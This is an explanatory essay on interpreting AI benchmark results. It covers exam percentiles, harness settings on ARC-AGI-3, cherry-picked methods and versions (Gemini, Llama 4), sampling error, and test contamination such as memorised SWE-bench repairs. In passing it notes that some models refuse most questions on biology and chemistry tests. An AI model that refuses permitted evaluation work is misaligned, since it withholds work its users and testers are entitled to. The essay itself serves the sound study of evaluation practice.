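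A few days after GPT-4's release, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* that even a model that has never seen a particular exam question has seen many similar ones, so it can often answer with much shallower reasoning than a person needs. Such reasoning may not be enough when a lawyer has to work out the consequences of a new technology or court ruling. Bar exams also give too much weight to subject knowledge, which is what language models are best at, and too little to practical skills. For these reasons, they think exams designed for people lack construct validity when applied to models, meaning that the exams don't measure the ability they are supposed to.

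Oranje (2023), who runs assessment programmes at the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which makes the exam, was "surprised and disappointed" that GPT-4 did not get everything right. Oranje thinks a system that can draw on so much recorded expertise should be able to work out the answers. Martínez similarly points out that people take the exam without books, while a model that has absorbed so much text effectively has books to consult.

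These arguments show that the exam is weak evidence of GPT-4's ability to do legal work, but not that GPT-4 lacked that ability. Martínez's figures do give some reason to doubt GPT-4's ability, since it did worst on the essays, which resemble a lawyer's work more closely than multiple-choice questions do.

Scores on the same exam can still be informative, even if they mean something different for a model than for a person. Katz and colleagues gave the same multiple-choice questions to several generations of models. An early version of GPT-3 got 34.2% right, GPT-3.5 got 45.1%, ChatGPT got 49.2% and GPT-4 got 75.7%. Guessing would give 25%. Whatever kind of reasoning GPT-4 used, it could answer many legal questions that its predecessors could not. In 2022, Bommarito and Katz used the earlier results to predict that a model would pass the multiple-choice part of the exam within 18 months, and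 GPT-4 did so by March 2023.

This reply works well for claims about legal knowledge and for comparisons between models, but those comparisons require only the raw scores. The result became famous because of the human percentile, and the reply is weakest as a defense of that figure. A comparison with lawyers would require evidence that models with higher exam scores also do better legal work, and of how much better.

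Narayanan and Kapoor suggested collecting more direct evidence. A somewhat better test would compare models with professionals who have internet access, as they do at work. It would be better still to test models on the tasks that professionals actually do, or to study professionals who use the models as tools.

### What replaced the exams

Developers have since moved partly in that direction, although some of their tests still look like exams. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, has questions from so many specialised fields that no single person could be expected to do well on all of them. No group of human candidates takes it, so developers have no percentile to report.

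Mathematical olympiads are the main exception, because people do take them. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, reviews the results for the two models Anthropic released in June 2026. Mythos 5 scored 99.8% on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 96.7% for the earlier Opus 4.8. The contest is marked out of 42 in whole points, so losing one point would reduce the score to 97.6%. The 99.8% must therefore be an average over several attempts or graders, whereas a pupil gets one attempt.

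In July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad, AFP reported in "AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest". Only seven of the 666 human contestants got perfect scores, according to NDTV. These contestants are a far stronger comparison group than the February bar candidates, because each country sends at most six pupils, chosen through its own competitions.

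Olympiad results also need less interpretation than bar exam scores, because a model that writes a correct proof has done actual mathematics. Whether that ability extends to research is still uncertain, since olympiad problems have known solutions that a talented teenager can find in a few hours. Proofs, like essays, also need graders. In 2025, the olympiad's own coordinators graded Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI had former medallists grade its answers.

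A perfect score also leaves no room to show that the next model is better. Developers have therefore turned to harder problems, but models soon score close to 100% on these too. OpenAI announced a score of 98% for Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of mathematics problems. Vellum, a company that makes tools for AI developers, lists the exact figure as 97.6%, against 87.8% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic considers GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, no longer useful as a test now that Fable 5 scores 94% on it.

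Much of the space in recent announcements goes to tasks that resemble paid work. Many of these leave more room for improvement:

| Test | What the model does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal database migration tasks | Moves data between database systems | GPT-6 Astra 63.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol 42.7% |
| AutomationBench | Completes business processes from start to finish | Claude Fable 5 17.4%, Opus 4.8 15.5% |
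| GDP.pdf | Answers requests about real documents | Claude Fable 5 29.8%, GPT-5.5 24.9% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Writes code changes that a project's maintainer would accept | Claude Fable 5.2 49.1% |

The last score comes from Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2".

These tests partly meet Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because a model that can migrate a database has shown a skill that somebody would pay for. But they are harder for an ordinary reader to interpret than the bar exam was. The reader can't tell from Astra's percentage whether an experienced engineer would complete 60% of OpenAI's migration tasks or nearly all of them. Outsiders also can't try the tasks, which are internal to OpenAI.

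Developers have largely stopped reporting human percentiles. thezvi lists several dozen results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, none of them as a human percentile, and OpenAI's headline figures for Astra are percentages of the maximum score. One likely reason is that percentiles stop being useful once nearly all models would be in the 99th.

OpenAI has a test, GDPval, in which experts compare a model's work with that of an experienced professional on the same task. But TechRepublic pointed out in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* that OpenAI had left GDPval out of Astra's launch materials. The omission was odd because OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as outperforming humans "at most economically valuable work", and its president, Greg Brockman, was presenting Astra as the start of the AGI era.

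Another version of the test, GDPval-AA, compares models with each other. It uses Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, graders should prefer its work with a probability of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Fable 5 was rated 42 points higher than Opus 4.8, so graders should prefer its work about 56% of the time. A customer can use this to choose between the two models, but would need the original comparison with professionals to judge whether either is good enough to do an employee's work.

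## Benchmark scores and the conditions behind them

In its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists three scores on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3: 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI says in a footnote that Astra's score comes from OpenAI's own harness, which changes two settings. The scores for Sol and Opus 5 come from the standard harness of ARC Prize, the nonprofit that makes the test. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness.

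None of these figures is wrong, but a benchmark score depends on both the model and the test conditions, and Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% were obtained under different conditions.

### The conditions a reader needs

The table lists eight conditions that can change a score, with examples from Astra's release.

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | OpenAI's scores for GPT-5.6 Sol apply to the version in its API and Codex, which differs slightly from the one in ordinary ChatGPT conversations |
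| Harness | Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 score is 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another |
| Tools | The models had tools for Humanity's Last Exam but not for ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding things on a screen |
| Reasoning effort | In the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum |
| Number of attempts | On SRE-Bench, a test of taking software apart, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four |
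| Scoring rule | OpenAI adjusts the HealthBench Professional scores for the length of the answer |
| Task subset | For OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI used only the tasks that work without internet access |
| Tester | OpenAI ran the Claude models on HealthBench Professional itself |

The effect of one condition can also depend on another. Reasoning effort, for example, greatly changes Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness but barely changes it in the other.

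### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells. Players have to work out the rules and the goal of each game by trial and error. The ARC Prize Foundation explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that it gave each game to ten members of the public and considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them finished it. When the test launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%.

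The score depends on how efficiently a model plays as well as on how far it gets. For each level that the model completes,

score = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the number that a typical successful person took. If the person needed 10 actions and the model needed 100, the model gets 1% for that level. If it needed 20, it gets 25%. There is a small, capped bonus for beating the human figure. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the last is worth a third of the total and the first only a fifteenth. A level that the model doesn't finish scores zero.

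Models that perform quite differently can therefore get similar scores. A model that finished every level with about 26% more actions than the human baseline would score 62.7%. A model that matched the baseline on the first four levels of every five-level game but never finished the fifth would score about 67%.

A score of 100% is also well above what an average person gets. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The average can be this low because the baseline for each level includes only the people who completed it, while someone who gives up gets nothing for the remaining levels.

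Scores also depend on which set of games is used. There are 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. In the standard harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private one. ARC Prize, which makes the test, has been inconsistent about how these two sets compare. Its original paper describes the public games as easier, which fits Sol's scores, but its current testing policy describes them as harder.

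### What OpenAI's harness changed

In March, ARC Prize gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, and carried each model's written reply over to the next turn. That reply leaves out most of the private reasoning that recent models do before answering.

Sol's 7.8% puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI examined some of Sol's attempts and found two causes in the harness. First, the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Second, the harness dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

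OpenAI then switched on two API features. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its standard settings keep comparisons between companies fair. There was also some dispute about whether ARC Prize had used an older type of API that lacked features.

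When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize ran the model both ways. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisation calls the second setup the Provider Adapter. It uses the same two features, retained reasoning and compaction. These are the scores on the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
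| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the adapter at no reasoning effort than without it at maximum effort. The 99.9% run with the adapter cost $18,817, while the 62.7% run without it cost $26,098, presumably because a model that retains its conclusions doesn't have to work them out again.

In the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its reasoning in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. ARC Prize doesn't discuss this result.

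OpenAI announced the highest of the six adapter scores, 99.9%, which Astra achieved at high effort. Forlini reports that the draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%, the score at maximum effort. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run rather than average several, so the difference is not good evidence that Astra plays better at lower effort. The six adapter scores average 98.3%, and luck could easily account for most of the variation among them.

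### Best performance or equal conditions?

OpenAI has a good case for the adapter. The two features are on in ChatGPT and Codex, any programmer can use them, and neither is specific to ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI also trained its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so a harness that deletes it tests them under conditions few customers would choose.

ARC Prize wants to compare models that have the same minimal interface and must decide for themselves what to write down. It believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions, since the human testers had no briefing or tools.

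It originally objected to harnesses because they can contain the designer's intelligence. Before launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and tried them on the rest. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The Next Web mentions a later, more extreme case in which Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

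This objection is weak in the case of OpenAI's adapter, which has no built-in strategy for the games. In the March paper, ARC Prize predicted that the most general ideas from harnesses would end up in the companies' own APIs. ARC Prize now reports results from both setups. It also tested Astra in a third harness that let the model run code, and Astra wrote its own maze solver for one game. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

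The choice of harness can change which model ranks first. The table shows the best reported scores for four models. The standard scores for the last three come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Fable 5.2's adapter score comes from ARC Prize's *Results* page. ARC Prize doesn't name the harness there, but the adapter is the only likely source of a score that high.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
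|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, scores slightly higher than Claude Fable 5.2 when both use the adapter, but much lower when neither does. (The blogger thezvi gave Fable 5.2's standard score as 79% in November, which would not change the order.) Without the adapter, Gemini 4 Argon's score drops by 48 points and Fable 5.2's by about 16. The same interface therefore handicaps some models much more than others, which is either a flaw in the standard harness or the difference it is meant to measure.

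A company choosing a model for its own product will mostly care about the adapter scores, since it can use the same features, and the four models are nearly equal on those. The standard harness scores are more useful to a researcher who wants to know how well a model performs with only its own notes. Neither learns anything from comparing scores across the two columns.

That comparison spread in September. The Next Web admits that its launch story set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8% without mentioning the harness. The like-for-like figures are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, which is still a large improvement. ARC Prize has promised to label each result with its harness, but its Results page lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in the same column without harness labels.

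### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4

Companies were comparing scores obtained under different conditions well before harnesses became a concern. When Google announced its Gemini models on 6 December 2023, it said that the largest, Gemini Ultra, was the first model to outperform human experts on the multiple-choice test MMLU. Its comparison table listed scores of 90.0% for Gemini Ultra and 86.4% for GPT-4. Small labels under the scores showed that the two models had been tested with different methods.

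GPT-4's score was the one OpenAI had published. The model saw five solved examples and then answered each question once. Gemini Ultra wrote out its reasoning and an answer 32 times for each question. If enough of the 32 answers agreed, Google used the most common one. Otherwise, Google used the model's most likely answer when it gave no reasoning. Google set the required level of agreement using a separate set of questions.

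In its technical report, *Gemini* (2023), Google gave the scores for both models under both methods:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 reasoned answers, with the agreement rule | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Gemini and GPT-4 each scored higher than the other under one of the two methods. Google's headline compared Gemini's better score with GPT-4's worse one, which widened Gemini's lead from 2.7 points to 3.6. This is a small exaggeration compared with hiding that Gemini trailed GPT-4 under the usual method.

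The agreement rule also helped Gemini much more than GPT-4. With a plain majority vote among the 32 answers, Gemini Ultra scored 85.0%, while GPT-4 scored 87.3%, the same as with the rule. Google disclosed these results and did nothing improper by finding a method that suited its own model, but it had less incentive to find the best method for GPT-4. Microsoft had that incentive because it sells access to OpenAI's models, and less than a week later its researchers reported in *Steering at the Frontier* (2023) that GPT-4 could reach 90.1% with their own, more elaborate set of prompts.

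### Several attempts

Gemini's 32 answers had to produce one final choice, and the model got no hint about which of them was right. Some benchmarks are more generous and count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. If a model has a probability p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 40% chance of solving each problem in a single attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in four independent attempts is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%. One company's table could therefore list the model at 40% and another's could list the same model at 87%.

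Attempts are rarely independent, though. Suppose a model can always solve 40% of the tasks and can never solve the others. It would score 40% however many attempts it had. Real models fall between these extremes, and OpenAI's figures for SRE-Bench show how far apart two models can be:

| Model | One attempt | Four attempts, if independent | Four attempts, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.98% | 99.2% |
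| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 96.2% | 68.7% |

Sol failed 44% of the tasks on a single attempt and solved less than a third of those when given three more, so most of them were apparently too hard for it. Astra solved nearly all of the tasks it had failed when given more attempts, so its failures were mostly due to chance. A reader who used the formula to estimate Sol's four-attempt score from its one-attempt score would get a number that is much too high.

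A score from several attempts is relevant only to users who can recognise a success. A programmer with good automatic checks can let a model try four times and keep the version that passes. Somebody who asks four times for a summary of a contract may have no idea which one is correct, so the one-attempt score is the relevant one for them.

A developer can also run the whole test repeatedly under different conditions and publish the best result, a practice AI researchers call "benchmaxxing". Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, the Stanford researchers who criticised Astra's system card, told Forlini that a company can do this very quickly and that it helps with marketing. OpenAI openly runs tests at different levels of reasoning effort and publishes the best result, though the effect on ARC-AGI-3 was small, since Astra's best adapter score was less than two points above its average.

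### Llama 4 on LMArena

Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025 and announced that one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena. On this website, people type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena uses the votes to calculate Elo ratings. Maverick's score put it in second place, behind a Google model.

Meta earned this score with a version that people could not download. This version, which Meta described in the announcement as an "experimental chat version" and in small print as optimised for conversation, gave long, cheerful answers full of emojis. The version that Meta released came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

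LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters, and that Meta had not interpreted the site's policy the way LMArena expected developers to. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could see what the voters had seen, and said it would update its rules. According to Forlini, Meta denied having artificially boosted its scores, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

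Later that month, Singh and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went beyond one model. LMArena let some companies test unreleased versions privately and then choose which version's score to publish. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the months before Llama 4. They also found that a few large companies received much more of the user-vote data than developers of open models did, and that training on such data improves a model's results on this kind of test.

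Choosing the best of many scores raises the result even if all the versions are equally good, because some will score high by luck. If 27 identical versions each get a score with a typical error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors and that its own policy on private testing had been public for a year. It argued that developers test several versions to release the one people like best, which is good for users, and that any company could do the same. It also rejected the idea that the winning version is merely lucky, because the versions really differ. It added that new votes keep coming in once a model is public, so the effect of early luck should fade.

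The point about new votes is a good answer to the statistical objection if the company releases the same model that is on the leaderboard, but Meta released a different one. Luck also can't explain a fall from second place to 32nd. The more serious problem was that a reader who saw "Llama 4 Maverick" next to a score couldn't tell that two different models had that name.

### Sampling error

Even when all the conditions are identical, a score is only an estimate, because a benchmark contains a limited number of questions. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, and the questions are like a random sample of all the similar ones the test could have included, the typical error (the standard error) is

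√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 80% on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The model's true ability is probably within about 3.5 points of the score. If a second model scores 82% on another 500 questions of the same kind, the difference is very weak evidence that it is the better model. When both models answer the same questions, as they usually do, the comparison is somewhat more precise because neither gets an easier set.

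MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the standard error of a 90% score is about a quarter of a point. Chance therefore doesn't explain Gemini Ultra's 2.7-point deficit on the usual method, but it could easily account for Microsoft's lead of a tenth of a point.

Many newer benchmarks are much smaller because hard tasks are expensive to write. OpenAI's ExploitBench (June–August 2026) contains just 20 recent software flaws. Astra's score of 39.0% on it could have a standard error of up to 11 points.

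The hardest tier of FrontierMath also seems small. Astra's 97.6%, Fable 5.1's 87.8% and Opus 5's 73.2% match solving 40, 36 and 30 problems out of 41. If the tier has 41 problems, Astra solved four more than Fable 5.1, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

It would also explain some of the changes that Forlini found in the announcement. On launch day, OpenAI lowered Fable 5.1's score from 87.8% to 78%. By the next day it was 83%, and a copy from 5 September shows 87.8% again. The difference of nearly ten points could come from only four problems. OpenAI's explanation that most tests have noise of a few percentage points is therefore plausible, and the noise could be larger on a test this small. But noise doesn't explain why OpenAI published three different scores for a rival's model in two days.

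The formula covers only chance in the choice of questions. It doesn't account for errors in the answer key, variation between a model's runs, or a change of harness, which moved a score by 37 points in the ARC-AGI-3 results. It also assumes that the model hasn't seen the questions before.

### How developers report the conditions

The Astra announcement has 17 footnotes, many of them about test conditions. Some footnotes change how a reader should interpret the main table.

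In the ExploitBench row for June to August, OpenAI lists 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for Sol, making Astra's score about seven times as high. In a footnote, OpenAI attributes Sol's low score to the test stopping the model after 300 turns, a limit that customers wouldn't face. With fewer interruptions, Sol scored 11.5%, and Astra's score was a little over three times as high. OpenAI used the higher figure for a while before returning to 5.5%. It told Forlini that the 11.5% came from a level of reasoning that Sol's customers can't buy.

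OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions for the coding test FrontierCode, such as to avoid unnecessary test files and unrelated changes. OpenAI says that it did not optimise these instructions for the test and that they resemble the ones in its own coding product, but they are quite close to what a strict reviewer would want. Astra scored 53.3% on the main set, against 53.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 53.4% for Opus 5, so without the instructions it could well have lost narrowly instead of tying.

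The "Claude Fable" scores on two of the tests come from Claude Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards. On ExploitGym, another hacking test, OpenAI also removed the usual six-hour time limit for its own models, though it says this had little effect because the models are fast.

For BenchCAD, a test of technical design, OpenAI used scores from a modified version that Anthropic described in its system card for Fable 5.1. Anthropic had also changed the tasks and grading for OSWorld 2.0, but there OpenAI used scores from the official settings. Both choices may be reasonable, but a reader would need both companies' documents to see that the Claude columns mix scores from modified and official versions of tests.

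OpenAI omits two details that matter for nearly every row: the reasoning effort behind each score and, in most cases, the number of questions. It says only in general terms that it chose the best effort, and without the number of questions, nobody can work out the sampling error.

A developer can also report the conditions incorrectly. Within two days of publishing its system card for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had corrected an effort level and the labels on some figures, and listed the corrections in the card's changelog. Even if the score is right, a customer who copies the wrong effort level from a card will get different results or a different bill. Readers of the first version can use the changelog to see what was corrected.

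### Choosing the tests and the rivals

Developers also choose which tests to report and which competitors to include. These choices can mislead readers even if every score is correct and every footnote is complete.

A score can be missing from a table for reasons other than hiding a defeat. OpenAI gives no ARC-AGI-3 score for Claude Fable 5.1, but ARC Prize's Results page has none either. OpenAI says it left the Fable models out of three biology and chemistry tests because they refuse most of the questions. Fable 5.1 also came out only two days before Astra, so some results probably didn't exist yet.

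Other gaps favor OpenAI. On the Coding Agent Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, OpenAI lists 67.0 for Astra and 68.1 for Claude Opus 5 but gives no score for Fable 5.1, which leads the index with 70, according to The Next Web. In the alignment section, only one of the six rows includes a rival model. Most of the others are OpenAI's own tests, so a reader can see that Astra improved on Sol but not whether it is better than other companies' models.

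The choice of test matters most when two tests seem to measure the same thing. Under the heading "Long Context", OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% and 96.3%, far above Sol, on two results from its own benchmark of finding particular items in very long texts. However, Artificial Analysis found that Astra was worse than Sol at reasoning over long texts, and also found declines in customer support for banks and in scientific programming, according to The Next Web. Both findings about long texts could easily be right, because finding a sentence in a long document is a different skill from drawing a conclusion from all of it. But someone who read only the announcement would expect Astra to be better at both.

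OpenAI included some unflattering results. Its table shows Astra at 61.2 on Artificial Analysis's general Intelligence Index, barely above Sol's 60.9 and behind all three Claude models in the row. This result is useful partly because OpenAI neither designed the index nor chose its tests. A customer comparing Astra with Sol would see a much smaller improvement in this row than in their ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.9% and 7.8%.

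## Whether the test questions were already known to the model

A model can score well on a benchmark because it can solve the problems or because of contamination. Contamination means that test questions or answers are in the model's training data or in material it can look up during the test.

Contamination can happen without anyone cheating. Researchers publish benchmarks so that others can check and reuse them, and web crawlers collect them along with other web content. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) notes that answers also get onto the web through academic papers, blog posts and discussions on the code-sharing site GitHub.

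### Searching the training data

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 described an early check for overlap between test questions and training data. For each benchmark, OpenAI looked for sequences of 8 to 13 words that appeared in both, ignoring capitals and punctuation. It marked every question with a match as possibly contaminated, then compared the model's score on the unmarked questions with its score on the whole benchmark. OpenAI had meant to delete such overlaps before training, but a programming error left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

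For most benchmarks, the two scores were close. But on three reading tests, the check flagged more than 90% of the questions. The passages came from public websites that were also in the training data, but in every case OpenAI inspected, the questions and answers were not. So a match doesn't prove that the model saw the answer.

For GPT-4, OpenAI matched characters instead of words. It removed all spaces and symbols from the test questions and the training data, picked three random strings of 50 characters from each question, and searched the training data for them. If it found any of the three, it counted the question as contaminated. It then scored the model again without the contaminated questions to get the second set of exam scores. During the check, OpenAI also found that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, had got into the training data by accident, so it left that benchmark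 out of its results.

Both methods find copies but miss rewordings. Suppose a test contains this question:

"A ferry carries 48 cars on its morning crossing and half as many in the afternoon. How many cars does it carry that day?"

Suppose also that a website in the training data has this version, followed by the answer, 72:

"Each morning 48 vehicles cross by ferry. The afternoon boat takes half that number. What is the daily total?"

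The longest phrase the two versions share is "the afternoon". Neither of OpenAI's checks would detect a match, although a model that had learned the second version would have a good chance of answering the first correctly. A German translation would share only the number 48.

Scoring the model again without the matches can be misleading, because the questions that leak most are often the oldest and best known, and these may be easier or harder than the rest. A lower score on the remaining questions could therefore mean that they are harder, and the score could stay the same even if the model had memorized some of the removed questions.

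Outsiders can run the same kind of search only on public training data, so they can't do it for OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude. The *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a public website, runs such searches on several open collections of text and accepts new benchmarks from anyone.

Anthropic has since added a check on the model's answers, described in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered its most capable model so far. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a page of notes on the card, a Claude model compared each of Mythos Preview's software repairs with the official one and rated, from 0 to 1, how likely it was that Mythos Preview had memorized it. Anthropic then removed the suspicious tasks and recalculated the score, using stricter and looser limits on the rating. *Section 6*, from the same notes, reports that the model's improvement remained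 at every limit. Anthropic left out MMMU-Pro, a test with images, because it couldn't resolve its doubts about contamination.

This check can catch a memorized answer even if the training data contained it in another form. But a short, correct repair may resemble the official one because there is only one sensible way to write it, and a model may reword an answer it remembers. The judge is another model from the same company. The result supports the overall improvement but is weak evidence about any single task.

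Developers do not yet routinely check whether test questions were in a model's training data. The table of contents in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has no section on this problem, known as contamination. In the passage on training data, Anthropic mentions removing duplicates and classifying text, but not removing test questions.

### Questions written after the cutoff

Outsiders can use a simpler method and test a model only on questions written after its training data ended. LiveCodeBench, which university researchers introduced in 2024, collects problems from programming contests and records their dates, so a tester can choose those newer than the model's cutoff. The tester can also compare the model's accuracy on problems from different months. A sudden fall suggests that the model had seen the earlier problems. LiveCodeBench found such a fall in a DeepSeek model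 for problems from about September 2023 onward.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who criticized GPT-4's exam scores, had also tested GPT-4 on problems from the contest site Codeforces. The model, whose stated cutoff was September 2021, could regularly solve easy problems from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September. It seems unlikely that easy problems became much harder within a week.

The method also works against paraphrases and translations, and it doesn't need access to the training data, but the developer must state the cutoff date honestly and exactly. A tester who relied on GPT-5.6 Sol's stated cutoff of 16 February 2026 would count questions from March to May as unseen, but Li and colleagues measured its cutoff as June.

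Their fitted curve, which falls in a straight line over the seven months from November 2025 to June 2026, gives a rough size for the error. In March, with three of those months left, Sol would still have had 43% of its extra accuracy, and in May 14%. The exact months are uncertain, and Sol may know less about new programming problems than about financial news, but a tester who began in March could still be measuring memory as well as skill. This matters for people who use past data to test whether a model can pick shares. Li and colleagues found that Sol became significantly worse at ranking American assets by their returns, relative to comparison models, after its measured cutoff.

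OpenAI may have acted in good faith. An early cutoff date is cautious for users because it discourages them from relying on the model's thin knowledge of recent months, but a later date is safer for testers.

However, a later date leaves fewer questions. Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026 with a stated cutoff of June, so in early December a tester has five months of new material. Ten programming contests with six problems each would provide 60 problems. If a model solves half of them, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish most leading models. Waiting would provide more problems, but by then the developer will probably have released another model with a later cutoff.

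New questions may also be harder than old ones. LiveBrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, uses only facts from the last 90 days and checks the difficulty of its questions with human testers. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that people needed about as long for these questions as for those in an older test, BrowseComp, and solved a similar share. Models did worse on the new questions, and without search they got fewer than 2% right. The most likely explanation is that they had been answering part of the older test from memory.

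Kadam reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve the code that models write and found that few dealt with contamination.

### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

For about a year and a half, SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of how well models repair software. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a problem report in one of 12 public Python projects on GitHub. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the human repair, and writes a change. The change must pass all of the task's automated tests, which the model cannot see. Some of these tests failed before the human repair and passed after it, and the others passed both times.

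The projects, issue reports and fixes in SWE-bench were all public, and most were years older than the models. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) tested whether ten models could name the file that needed changing when given only the project's name and the text of the report. The best model named the correct file for 76% of the tasks, while the best result on similar tasks from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and PyTorch, was 53%.

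Leaving out the reports that mention the file made little difference. OpenAI's o3 still named the right file 70% of the time, against 47% for the other projects. A better objection is that a model could know a project well without having seen the task. Someone who has worked on Django, one of the 12 projects, might guess that a fault in username checking is in validators.py. Liang and colleagues chose other well-known projects to allow for this, but the right file may be harder to guess in some of them.

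The results of their most direct test are harder to explain in this way. They gave models the lines of code just before a repair, without the problem report, and asked them to continue the code. Claude Opus 4 reproduced at least one part of the official repair word for word in 31.6% of the tasks, and o3-mini had the lowest rate of the eight models tested, at 11.7%. Some of the matches will be short, predictable lines, but that probably doesn't explain matches in almost a third of the tasks.

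None of this shows how much memorization raised the scores. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure that by disguising the projects. They reworded the problem reports, renamed files and functions (QuerySet, for example, became LedgerSuite), reordered the code, and rewrote the code around the fault without changing what it did. They ran the benchmark's tests on the reordered and rewritten code to check that it still worked and still had the fault. The disguise lowered four models' scores by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming had the largest effect.

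To check whether the disguise had simply made the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied it to tasks that were newer than the models. The models took more steps on these tasks but solved as many as they did without the disguise. This is good evidence that familiarity caused most of the drop on SWE-bench Verified, although the four models tested, which included GPT-5.1 and several small ones, were not the strongest of 2026.

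OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and keep the 500 best. On 23 February 2026, it announced that it would no longer report SWE-bench Verified scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, faulty tests and contamination.

OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

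| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests demand details that a correct repair doesn't need | 35.5% | The tests look for a function called get_annotation, a name that the report never mentions |
| The tests check for things the report doesn't ask for | 18.8% | The human repair fixed three problems and the tests cover all three, but the report describes one |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

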